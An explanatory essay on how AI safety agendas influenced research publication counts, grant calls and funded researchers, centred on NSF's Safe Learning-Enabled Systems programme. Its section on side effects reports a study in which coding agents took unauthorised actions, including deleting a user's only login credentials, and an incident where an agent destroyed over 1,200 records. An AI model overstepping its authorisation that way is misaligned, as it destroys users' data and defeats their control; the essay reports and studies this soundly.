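Agent foundations' share of papers fell by a factor of nearly 30 between 2020 and 2025, but its number of papers probably rose by two. The six-year total is 37, which leaves about 23 papers for the four years in between, or roughly six a year. The topic stayed about the same size while the rest of the field grew 38-fold. It would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share.

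Interpretability shows the same effect on a larger scale. In Silva and Oduro's grouping, interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5% of safety papers, but grew from 19 papers to about 417. Its share fell because the topic grew more slowly than the field, but the number of people working on it almost certainly did not fall.

Another problem is that the two studies differ on which area led in 2020, the starting year. According to the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro put interpretability well ahead in 2020.

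Both results are based on very few papers. The tracker includes 26 safety papers for 2020 and Silva and Oduro include 34, so moving one paper into or out of a topic changes that topic's share by about three or four percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark shares from years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

Changing which papers count as safety could easily reverse the order of robustness and interpretability in 2020. Silva and Oduro's three groups for robustness and defence, capability control, and threat modelling together had about six papers that year. Their rules classify papers on attacks against ordinary image classifiers as reliability, and there were few large language models to attack at the time. If all six papers were about robustness, moving 14 of the image-classifier papers into the safety class, out of 6,946 papers accepted that year, would have put robustness ahead of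 interpretability. A percentage from 2020 is therefore a poor starting point for any claim about which problems rose or fell. Combining several early years and publishing the raw counts would be safer.

### What three AI companies published

Conference counts mix company research with everyone else's. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers only papers strongly associated with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, chose 80 papers on making advanced AI systems safe, and assigned each to the best-fitting category.

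Of the 80 papers, 31 were about enhancing human feedback, which includes scalable oversight. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour), ten about robustness and nine about safety evaluations. Power-seeking and honesty had three papers each, safety by design and unlearning two each, and model organisms one. Multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted systems had none.

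Delaney and colleagues considered why companies might prefer some of these topics. Human feedback can reduce offensive answers and make a chatbot more useful, so a company has reasons to study it even if its managers care little about long-term safety. They did not expect companies' incentives to study model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design to increase much, and suggested that research on these topics might progress slowly without outside support.

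The count leaves out unpublished research, and companies may have good reasons not to publish work that would help attackers or competitors. It also excludes systemic safety by design. Delaney and colleagues drew on the 2016 and 2021 agendas when they chose their categories, so the count is not independent evidence that companies followed those agendas.

By December 2026 the count is more than two years out of date. The conference tracker is newer, but it is not a direct replacement. In the tracker, 107 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 have at least one Google DeepMind author, 74 have an OpenAI author and 51 have an Anthropic author. Some papers have authors from more than one company, and these totals include work led by people elsewhere. An evaluator could combine the tracker's published data on affiliations and subdomains to see how company research has changed since July 2024, then add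 papers and reports that were never presented at a conference.

### Why a problem may seem to have little work

A low count can mean that researchers solved the problem, renamed it, absorbed it into another topic or published their work elsewhere. It can also mean that they lacked funding or did not yet have a practical way to study it. Each explanation predicts different evidence. Side effects, which have no row in either conference study, are a useful test case.

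Researchers have not solved side effects. Krakovna and her co-authors said their 2018 penalty for side effects was not a complete solution, and current systems still do unnecessary damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded whether the agents did things the user had not authorised. In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some important login details. Three of the four products they tested deleted the login details.

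Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, three products with permissive settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product that ran it. The product's permission rules therefore mattered a great deal, as did the model's training.

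Another result closely matches Amodei and colleagues' point in the 2016 agenda that a designer worried about a vase can penalise breaking it but cannot list everything else a robot might damage. In paired tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they removed that passage.

Part of the apparent neglect arises because researchers study a listed problem under another name. Qu and colleagues call the behaviour "overeager" and treat it as a problem of authorisation, so a search for "side effects" could miss their paper. They based their scenarios on security guidelines and reported incidents, including one in 2025 in which a coding agent destroyed more than 1,200 records. They cite neither agenda and none of the penalties from Krakovna's and Turner's groups. An evaluator who finds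 the paper should probably count it as uptake, but its references contain no evidence that either agenda influenced it.

The names don't match exactly, because Qu and colleagues also count an agent that reads sensitive files without permission, even if it changes nothing, while the 2016 agenda was mainly concerned with disruption. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for generating safety tests for agents, still uses the old term but puts ignoring "harmful side effects" under "Goal–Norm Misalignment". In a talk called *Epistemic Side Effects*, a researcher extends the idea beyond the physical world and calls the extended problem "understudied".

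Other work on side effects has become part of a different topic. Overman and Bayati adapt Turner's penalty so that several weaker overseers can restrain a stronger agent. Their version measures how far an action changes the overseers' scores compared with a cautious default, rather than how it affects auxiliary goals. They test the method on a coding agent and in text-based games. If a codebook allows one label per paper, this one belongs under scalable oversight, and the ten-year-old line of research on side effects seems to have one paper fewer.

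The works they cite on side effects and cautious agents date from 2015 to 2021, while those on scalable oversight date from 2016 to 2025. This suggests that scalable oversight drew more sustained work. Two people's choice of references is weak evidence about a whole field, but it is consistent with the smaller number of side-effects papers on record after 2022.

Some of the work is also missing because of where it was published. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* cites four side-effects papers from Zilberstein's group. One appeared at AAAI, which is among Silva and Oduro's ten conferences but not the tracker's three. The others appeared in a journal and at IJCAI and AAMAS, two AI conferences that neither study covers.

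The gap can be larger for newer topics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which draws on preprints and forum posts, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy, 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, and six on weapons of mass destruction. Those 64 entries cover roughly one year, while the tracker found 55 dangerous-capability papers in eight years. The categories differ, and some of the preprints may later appear at conferences, so the difference is not an exact measure of how much the tracker missed. Still, a low conference count is poor evidence that researchers neglected a topic.

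Lack of money is a harder explanation to test by counting papers. Delaney and colleagues' warning about topics with weak commercial incentives fits the tiny conference counts for model organisms. But a topic may have few papers because funders rejected it, or little funding because hardly anyone applied. An evaluator would need rejected applications, or at least interviews with applicants, to tell which. Delaney and colleagues' account concerns companies' incentives, so it does not establish what work independent researchers could have got funded.

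There is good evidence that practical difficulties held back work on side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that the work needed to estimate reachability directly grows with the square of the number of states. A toy world with 100 states has 10,000 pairs of states to consider, and a world with a million states has a trillion. Turner's penalty also needed many auxiliary goals in the early toy worlds. The thesis reports that a single learned goal was enough in more complex environments, which made the method easier to use, but these environments were still simulations.

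Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to matter more as agents and their environments became more complex. Software agents now work in many such environments, where they can edit files, send messages and change databases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds only two core benchmarks for agent behaviour in 2023, followed by rapid growth that was fastest in 2025. The spread of agents that can delete a user's files explains this timing better than the 2016 list does, since the list gives no obvious reason for the work to have come nine years later.

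## Comparing grant calls with the wording of agendas

Money may explain why some listed problems drew more work than others, and funders usually publish what they are willing to pay for in grant calls. An evaluator can compare a call with an older agenda to see whether the funder adopted its topics or its phrases. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Collect dated calls, including ones that look nothing like the agenda. Calls often lead to other calls. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists programmes run by other funders.
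2. Align each call with the agendas that came out before it. For every sentence in the call, find the closest passage in each agenda and mark the pair as identical, reworded or merely on the same topic. Ideally, the person doing this doesn't know which agenda the evaluator has in mind, and also gets a document that nobody suspects, such as a government strategy.
3. Discount phrases that are common in the field.
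4. Look for documents that show who advised whom, such as acknowledgements, grant records, drafts and emails.
5. Note what the call leaves out and what it adds.

### A call that opens like an agenda

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a grant call from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), is a good test case because it resembles the 2021 agenda from its first line. NSF published the call on 27 February 2023 in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The planned budget was $20 million over two years for about 18 projects. A "learning-enabled system" is any system with machine learning components, such as a self-driving car.

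The first three rows of the table compare NSF's opening sentence with the first sentence of the abstract by Hendrycks and colleagues. The other rows pair later passages from the call with the nearest match anywhere in the agenda.

| NSF call, 2023 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, 2021 |
|---|---|
| "rapidly increase in size" | "rapidly increasing in size" |
| "acquire new capabilities" | "are acquiring new capabilities" |
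| "are deployed in high-stakes settings" | "are increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| Safety takes more than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" | Researchers should look beyond "accuracy, speed, and scalability" |
| Developers have "evaluated pointwise" on a fixed test set | Developers have "tested pointwise using specific cases" |
| Systems should be "robust to extreme events" | Systems should "endure extreme, unusual, or adversarial events" |
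| Systems need resilience to "unknown unknowns" | Systems are brittle in the face of "unknown unknowns" |
| Monitoring for "anomalous system behaviors" | Detectors that "monitor agent behavior for unexpected activity" |
| Finding "unexpected behavior" that black-box tests miss | Work to "discover unexpected model functionality" |
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "competent errors", in which an agent skilfully does the wrong thing |

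The two opening sentences are very close. Ignoring small words such as "in" and "are", and treating forms like "acquire" and "acquiring" as the same word, the agenda's sentence has 13 distinct words. Ten of them appear in NSF's sentence, in the same order. The other three are "machine", "learning" and "ML", where NSF has "artificial", "intelligence" and "AI". If $A$ is the set of words in the agenda's sentence and $B$ the set in NSF's, the share that carried over is

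$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|} = \frac{10}{13} \approx 0.77.$$

A program that looks only for long identical passages would miss this match, because the two sentences share at most four consecutive words. It is better to reduce words to their stems before comparing them.

The score of 0.77 also needs a baseline, which an evaluator could get by using the same measure to compare NSF's sentence with the first sentences of several hundred other AI abstracts. If none scores close to 0.77, the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence.

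### Discounting common phrases

Most of the other matches are weaker. "Unknown unknowns" was a famous phrase long before 2021, and people who study reliable systems have always written about anomalies and extreme events. NSF staff could have used all these words without seeing the agenda.

A simple way to allow for this is to give each shared phrase a weight based on its rarity. If $n$ of $N$ earlier documents contain the phrase, its weight is

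$$w = \log_{10}\frac{N}{n}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 AI papers from before September 2021 contain "unknown unknowns" and only two describe testing as "pointwise". The weights are 1.7 and 3.7, so the match on "pointwise" counts for about twice as much. It should probably count for even more, because the argument around the word matches too. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that testing on specific cases does little to establish a system's "completeness and coverage", and NSF wrote that "static coverage provides only limited assurance".

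The earlier documents should include other writing by the people who wrote the agenda. If Hendrycks had used the same opening sentence in a talk or a course, NSF could have taken it from there. Hendrycks and colleagues revised their agenda until June 2022, eight months before the call, so an evaluator should also check that each matching passage was already in the September 2021 version.

Comparing topics alone would not show which agenda the call resembles. NSF gave two examples of "silent failures": a system that reports unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data, and one that competently pursues the wrong objective. The 2016 agenda covers both, under distributional shift and reward hacking, so only the phrasing points to the 2021 agenda.

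### Who advised whom

A user named Dan H announced the call on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, within a day of its publication. Dan H described the $20 million as the result of "a year of negotiation" and thanked Open Philanthropy for its essential support.

Dan H is Dan Hendrycks, the first author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. His profile on a related forum links to danhendrycks.com, and he has written on LessWrong about choosing what to leave out of the agenda.

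The announcement makes it likely that Hendrycks took part in the negotiation or knew the people who did, but it doesn't name the negotiators or explain who wrote the call. Public records show several other ties:

- Hendrycks held fellowships from both NSF and Open Philanthropy at the time of the agenda, according to its acknowledgements.
- Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, three months before the call. Lawfare lists Hendrycks as the centre's director.
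- Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total.

These ties give the agenda's wording several ways to reach NSF, though they are not evidence of wrongdoing. A programme officer may have read the agenda and borrowed from it, in which case the agenda itself had some influence. But Hendrycks may have suggested the wording in a meeting, or Open Philanthropy may have sent NSF a draft. If Hendrycks helped to write the call, the call might have opened with much the same sentence even if the agenda had never appeared.

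Open Philanthropy had less influence after the call came out. Under the call's terms, the two private partners could "only observe the review process", and NSF made the award decisions. The partners' employees could not take part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. Any influence the partners had on the choice of projects therefore had to come mainly through the terms of the call. NSF later announced $10.9 million for a first set of projects.

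Alur and colleagues, whose 2025 workshop brought together researchers funded by the programme, gave another account of its origin. They wrote that the need for safe control systems and robots "was the catalyst" for it. Hendrycks could still have influenced how the call begins, even if robotics could explain why NSF wanted a programme. But their account is a reason not to treat one sentence as the history of the whole programme.

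Another possible influence is a campaign from early 2022, about a year before the call. The forum post *Action: Help expand funding for AI Safety by coordinating on NSF response* asked readers to help persuade NSF to make AI safety a topic for its Convergence Accelerator, a separate programme. It quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who said that a similar effort had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, which brought in $9 million, some of it for her own research. She also argued that even a failed campaign could make NSF's programme managers more sympathetic to AI safety. If it did, the people who wrote to NSF deserve some credit for the 2023 call.

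A comment on the post suggested that NSF staff could also have found many of the call's themes in the US government's 2019 strategic plan for AI research, which came out two years before the agenda. The plan had a section on safety and security that discussed emergent behaviour, wrongly specified goals and long-term safety, so it would make a good comparison document for the second step.

Drafts and correspondence could settle some of these questions. NSF is a federal agency, so an evaluator can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. An evaluator could also interview the four programme officers named in the call, two of whom attended the 2025 workshop. A draft without the borrowed sentence, followed by an email from Hendrycks suggesting it, would show that Hendrycks influenced the text. An officer's notes on the agenda from before the negotiation began would be better evidence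 that the agenda itself influenced the text.

On current evidence, NSF almost certainly got the agenda's wording from the document or from someone close to it. There is much less reason to think the agenda caused NSF to spend $20 million on safety, since Open Philanthropy's offer of money explains the spending at least as well.

### What NSF left out and added

NSF stated that research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". That excludes a large part of the agenda, including resistance to attack, the search for backdoors and cyber defence. It may also exclude some alignment research, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted learned reward functions to withstand another system searching for their errors, though NSF might not have considered that a security problem.

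The exclusion shows that NSF did not adopt the whole agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that defences were "struggling to keep pace with attacks" and that the problem needed much more research. But the exclusion is weak evidence against the agenda's influence on the rest of the call, because NSF may have wanted to avoid overlap with its programmes on computer security. The call's description of its scope also omits the agenda's proposals for modelling human values and for forecasting tools that would help governments make decisions.

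NSF also excluded proposals that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This fits the agenda well, since Hendrycks and colleagues had concentrated on cases where greater capabilities could make systems less safe.

This rule is narrower than Hendrycks's description in the announcement, which said it excluded any research with large side benefits for AI capabilities. A tool that shows how a model works could qualify even if it also helped developers build stronger models. Evaluators should therefore code the call rather than its publicity.

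NSF's main addition was a demand for guarantees. It wanted researchers to define safety precisely for a whole system, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and support that claim with rigorous evidence, such as a mathematical proof or analysis backed by experiments. The agenda has little on this beyond a suggestion to improve methods for certifying that a model resists attack.

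A match in a call's eligibility rules or review criteria should count for more than one in its introduction, which applicants can ignore. In the NSF call, most of the wording that resembles the agenda is in the synopsis and introduction. But the demand for guarantees also shaped the application form, which had four compulsory sections: components, rationale, safety plan and validation. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of them, and reviewers judged the rest partly on those four points.

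NSF also invited work on "interpreting the internal logic of learned models". Hendrycks later wrote, as Dan H, that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* omitted interpretability because of doubts about attempts to work out models' inner mechanisms. The agenda does propose tools to inspect models for hidden functions, which overlaps with NSF's aim. But NSF's emphasis on reverse-engineering probably came from someone else, which is further evidence that several people shaped the call.

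### Copies of copies

Two years later, Alur and colleagues wrote that safety "requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability", and that systems must be robust and monitored for unsafe behaviour. This passage is almost word for word from NSF's call, so it adds no independent evidence of the 2021 agenda's influence. An evaluator who compared their report only with the agenda might mistakenly count it as a second sign of that influence.

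Each rewriting of the passage took it a little further from the agenda. NSF had written about "extreme events", as Hendrycks and colleagues had, but Alur and colleagues wrote about "unexpected situations". They also applied the passage to autonomous systems, while NSF had applied it to AI in general. However, one of the four working groups at the workshop discussed attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the original programme.

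To avoid counting the same borrowing twice, evaluators can sort all the documents by date and compare each with every earlier one, not only with the agenda. If a call from 2025 is closer in wording to a call from 2023 than to the agenda, the funder most likely copied the earlier call. Similarly, if a funder reuses the same introduction in ten annual calls, they count as one case of adoption.

### When the funder writes the agenda

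Wording shared between a grant call and an agenda is much weaker evidence of the agenda's influence when the funder has written an agenda of its own. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, for example, is also a research agenda. It set out 21 research areas and about $40 million to spend over five months.

Some of the 21 areas resemble items on the older lists. "Reward hacking of human oversight" combines two of the five problems from 2016, and Hendrycks and colleagues listed backdoors in 2021. The call also cites the 2016 agenda, along with two other works, to support the claim that a sufficiently capable system could defeat training from human feedback. An evaluator who followed the first three steps would conclude that both agendas influenced Open Philanthropy.

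The fourth step makes that conclusion doubtful. Open Philanthropy drew up the list "in consultation with our technical advisors", and four of the 2016 agenda's authors were among its advisers when that agenda came out. It had funded a fellowship for Hendrycks before the 2021 agenda appeared. It was also already funding the field on a large scale. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records about $14.5 million in grants from April 2022. Similar wording could mean that the agendas influenced the funder, that the funder influenced the agendas, or that the people involved had been talking to one another for ten years.

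A likelihood ratio makes the difference clearer. It compares how probable the match would be if the published agenda had influenced the call with how probable it would be otherwise:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{influence})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{no influence})}.$$

Suppose a funder has no contact with an agenda's authors, and has a 50% chance of echoing the agenda's opening sentence if the agenda influenced it and a 1% chance otherwise. The ratio is 50, so an echo would be strong evidence of influence. Now suppose a funder has worked with the authors for years, and has a 90% chance of using a term like "reward hacking" if the agenda influenced it and an 80% chance otherwise. The ratio is about 1.1, so a match would be very weak evidence. These probabilities are invented. The NSF case falls somewhere between the two examples, because the call's opening sentence is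 far more distinctive than a technical term, but Hendrycks may have been in contact with the people who wrote it.

Open Philanthropy also described its choice of areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". A topic may therefore appear on the list because a staff member used to work on it, whether or not any agenda includes it.

The ranking of the areas is more useful than their names, because a count of matching topics would give them all the same weight. Open Philanthropy starred eight of the 21 areas as its favourites and set a high bar for three others. Reward hacking of human oversight had no star. Backdoors had one, but so did tests of methods for controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, a topic on neither older list.

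The call also helps to interpret NSF's exclusion. Its first group of topics is adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to break another team's safety measures, and four of the five topics in that group have stars. Open Philanthropy thus put adversarial testing at the top of its own list two years after it helped to pay for a programme that excluded defence against adversaries. Its interests may have changed as language models improved, and its 2025 topics were more about exposing a model's faults than about keeping out criminals. The exclusion in 2023 may also have been NSF's choice alone, so an evaluator can't assume that every funder of a joint call wanted every clause in it.

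The AI Safety Fund chose its own topics too. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, then awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees. Cybersecurity is also on the 2021 list. But the Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies, which have their own reasons to worry about hackers, so the overlap is weak evidence that they took the topic from an agenda.

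### Calls in 2026

The number of calls to compare has grown quickly. Klein (2026), in *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, counted more than $200 million in new funding announcements for alignment and safety research from governments, companies and international coalitions in the first quarter of 2026. This total may include money that funders have promised but not yet opened to applicants, so researchers need to trace each announcement to an official call before including it in a text comparison.

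A request for information collects advice and offers no money, so it doesn't belong in a count of grant calls. For example, Granted AI reported that a request for information for AI Forge, a joint initiative of NSF and the US defence research agency DARPA, closed on 22 June 2026. The agencies asked universities about their AI expertise, computing facilities and links with national security work. They expected later grants of roughly $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year.

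The request is still worth saving because it lets evaluators observe a call while it is taking shape. They can ask the universities for their responses and compare the request and responses with the eventual call for proposals. If a phrase from an agenda is missing from the request but appears in several responses and then in the call, it likely came from the responses. Evaluators can then ask the people who wrote those responses where they got the phrase.

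## Whether funded researchers changed direction

A funder can copy an agenda's wording into a grant call and then pay researchers to continue their existing work. To find out whether grants changed what researchers work on, an evaluator can collect each grantee's papers from several years before and after the award and score them for similarity to the call. If the early papers were already similar to it, the grant probably supported existing work. If the papers became more similar only after the award, the grant may have redirected the researcher, but the whole field may have been changing in the same way.

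Near-miss applicants, whose proposals fell just below the funding line, help to separate these explanations because they probably resemble the winners in most respects except the money. If $S$ is a group's average similarity to the call, the estimated effect of the money is

$$\left(S^{\text{won}}_{\text{after}} - S^{\text{won}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(S^{\text{lost}}_{\text{after}} - S^{\text{lost}}_{\text{before}}\right).$$

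Suppose the winners rise from 0.30 to 0.42 and the near misses from 0.30 to 0.38. Because the near misses rose by 0.08 without grants, a difference-in-differences analysis attributes only 0.04 of the winners' 0.12 rise to the money. This method assumes that both groups would have risen by the same amount without the grants.

The subtraction also removes any effect the call had on both groups, such as giving them ideas while they wrote their proposals. To measure that effect, the evaluator needs to compare applicants with similar researchers who never applied. Following the winners for some years after the grant ends would also show whether they stayed with the new topic or went back to an old one.

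### The first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards

NSF does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outsiders can make only the before-and-after comparison for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the programme whose call resembles the 2021 agenda. In 2023 NSF announced the programme's first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in total. The table sorts them by main subject.

| Project | Universities | Main subject |
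|---|---|---|
| Monitor that intervenes when a robot or car acts unsafely | Princeton | Robots and vehicles |
| Robot that learns from logical specifications | Pennsylvania | Robots |
| Stress tests for self-driving software | Virginia | Vehicles |
| Learning systems that face rare events in power networks | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems |
| Autonomous systems that adapt to unknown obstacles | Illinois, South Carolina | Control |
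| Safe learning before and after deployment | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Control |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Control |
| Mathematical assurances for generative AI | Harvard | Generative models |
| Safety constraints on generated sequences | UCLA, Illinois | Generative models |
| Detection of data unlike the training data | Wisconsin–Madison | General machine learning |
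| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | General machine learning |

Seven projects concern robots, vehicles, power systems or control, and two concern generative models. A coder who read only NSF's short summaries might count five projects in the first group instead of seven, because the robots in the two Pennsylvania projects appear mainly in the university's own accounts.

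The Wisconsin project could be classified either way. Li and Zhu (2025) open their slides, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, with a driving model that labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95% confidence. But one of their three lines of work is on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, so a looser rule would count the project under generative models, for a total of three.

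At least three of the 11 projects deal with unfamiliar data or rare events, which both older agendas cover. None of NSF's summaries mentions side effects or reward hacking, although the call invited work on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. If the programme increased work on the problems listed in the agendas, it did so more for some than for others.

### What the grantees had done before

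Rajeev Alur led the Pennsylvania project on robots that learn from logical specifications. According to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, an article from the university's GRASP robotics laboratory, he had worked for "a very long time" on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Two of the other three investigators, Osbert Bastani and Dinesh Jayaraman, were already collaborating on robotics. All four had worked together on the safety of learning systems at the university's centre for trustworthy AI.

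The team planned to have a robot cook pasta and set a table in a mock kitchen that the laboratory had built the year before the award. The experiments were new, so the team was not just relabelling old work, but the grant let its members combine and extend what they already did. The article is publicity, so it stresses how well the team suited the project. Still, reviewers tend to favour people with relevant experience, so this kind of competition favours researchers who continue their existing work.

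Sharon Li, who led the Wisconsin project, had also worked on its subject for years. In 2017 Li and two colleagues proposed a method for detecting images unlike a model's training data. In 2022, the year before the call, Li co-wrote *Training OOD (out-of-distribution) Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, which uses unlabelled "wild" data from deployment. Two of the funded project's three lines of work also involve learning from wild data. The third looks more like a change, since Li and Zhu cite a 2025 paper on how language models that also process images handle unfamiliar data. However, so many machine learning researchers took up language models in those years that the grant may have had little to do with this change.

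Sandhya Saisubramanian received an award that was not among the first 11. *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the ASSET Center's programme for a 2025 meeting of grantees, lists her talk, "No Bad Surprises", on aligning agents with human norms. She co-wrote a survey of side effects in 2020, so she was working on one of the problems from 2016 well before NSF offered funding for it. Her later papers would count as uptake, but she should not be counted as someone the funding programme recruited.

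Relabelling is easier to suspect in another later award, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. Its abstract begins with learning systems "rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities" and goes on to systems "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". Both phrases come almost unchanged from the call. Applicants have good reason to repeat a funder's language, so the similarity is weak evidence about the research. An evaluator would have to compare the methods in the investigators' earlier and later papers to establish whether the research itself had changed.

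The 2025 workshop report supports the impression of continuity. Alur and colleagues write that most of the programme's investigators "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods". (Cyber-physical systems are machines under computer control, such as aircraft and power grids.) Their report also proposes research on interpretability, groups of AI agents and attacks against language models. These proposals don't show what the grantees themselves had moved to, because the organisers had invited researchers from machine learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion.

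A few people from control theory did extend their work to generative AI. *Human–AI Safety* (2024), by Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, who both attended the workshop, sets out a plan for connecting control theory's safety guarantees with generative models. The paper comes closer to showing a change of direction than any of the awards' titles do. But the spread of chatbots gave control theorists a reason to do this even without a grant.

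### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best-known estimate of how much money it takes to redirect researchers comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which also runs open competitions where applicants choose the topic. Myers compared the text of each call with the abstracts of each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. The similarity of documents $a$ and $b$ is

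$$\text{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}, \qquad w_{j,x} = \lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}.$$

Here $f_j$ is how common topic $j$ is in the literature, and $\lambda_{j,x}$ rises with the number of times the topic occurs in document $x$. Two abstracts that both discuss dengue fever therefore gain more similarity from the shared topic than two that both mention cells.

Myers then estimated how similarity and money affected the decision to apply. Of the roughly 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call in the data, only about one in 1,800 led to an application. Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

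A funder would have to offer about four times as much money in expectation to make a scientist equally willing to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. Myers's examples show that this is a small change of topic. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, one possible next project is a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project about one standard deviation less similar than that is a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys. An earlier version of the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of such a change at an extra $1 million a year.

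NIH paid far less than that. First-year awards from targeted calls were only about 9% larger than comparable open grants, or about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. Premiums that small will mostly attract scientists who already work on related topics. The fourfold estimate may also partly reflect dislike of the topics on offer, since NIH staff said they used targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have had reasons for leaving those gaps.

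The exact price should not be applied to AI. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who studies attacks on image classifiers can start attacking language models without a new laboratory, though they may spend more on computing. Roboticists are closer to the biologists because they need equipment such as mock kitchens and four-legged robots. Specialised knowledge is hard to replace in any field. An expert in control theory, for example, needs time to learn how language models work and may publish less in the meantime. The general result probably does apply to AI: awards averaging under $1 million per project, often shared between universities, are more likely to attract researchers from neighbouring topics than from distant ones.

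### Rejected applicants moved too

For *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) obtained from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research every application to 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018, including the rejected ones. This let them make a comparison that outsiders cannot make for the NSF programme. The working-paper version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), describes 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. The study measured how similar the scientists' papers were to each call in the five years before and after it, and matched the applicants with comparable scientists in Sweden who had not applied.

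Rejected applicants moved their research towards the call by 0.116 standard deviations more than non-applicants did. Winners did not move significantly further than rejected applicants (the estimated difference was −0.016), and they did not publish significantly more papers.

Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives people ideas and contacts, and that those who lose find money elsewhere. If so, the call for proposals had an influence that comparing only winners with losers would miss. Alternatively, people may apply when they are already about to change topic, in which case neither the call nor the grant caused the change. The 2026 version says that the study has not definitively separated these effects. The study also had so few winners that it could have missed a modest effect of the money.

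*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that funded US scientists moved closer to the grant's topic than matched scientists who did not win these grants. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for general NSF calls. This is compatible with the Swedish result, because rejected applicants can move as far as winners even when winners move further than the matched scientists. The findings suggest that funders who want to redirect researchers should design their calls to attract newcomers.

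### Whether the change lasts

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Recipients whose funder chose the topic changed their research interests more than those who proposed their own aims, but both groups tended to drift back towards their original interests when their funding ended. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Dinerstein (2019) reports that a working paper by Myers found a similar return.

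A study of Norwegian and Swiss grants found smaller changes of direction. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a 2026 summary from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger changes of topic than open ones. In both countries, researchers' interests changed gradually under either kind of grant. The contrast with Britain may come from differences between programmes, since funders call many kinds of scheme "targeted".

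It is too early to run this test on the NSF awards. Alur's team started work in October 2023, so a three-year project would have ended only this autumn, and papers take time to appear. NSF has since archived the call, so a future evaluator could see what grantees do when they can no longer apply to the same programme.

### Funders named in safety papers

For the wider field, the three-conference tracker searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a chosen list of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120, or about 5%. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

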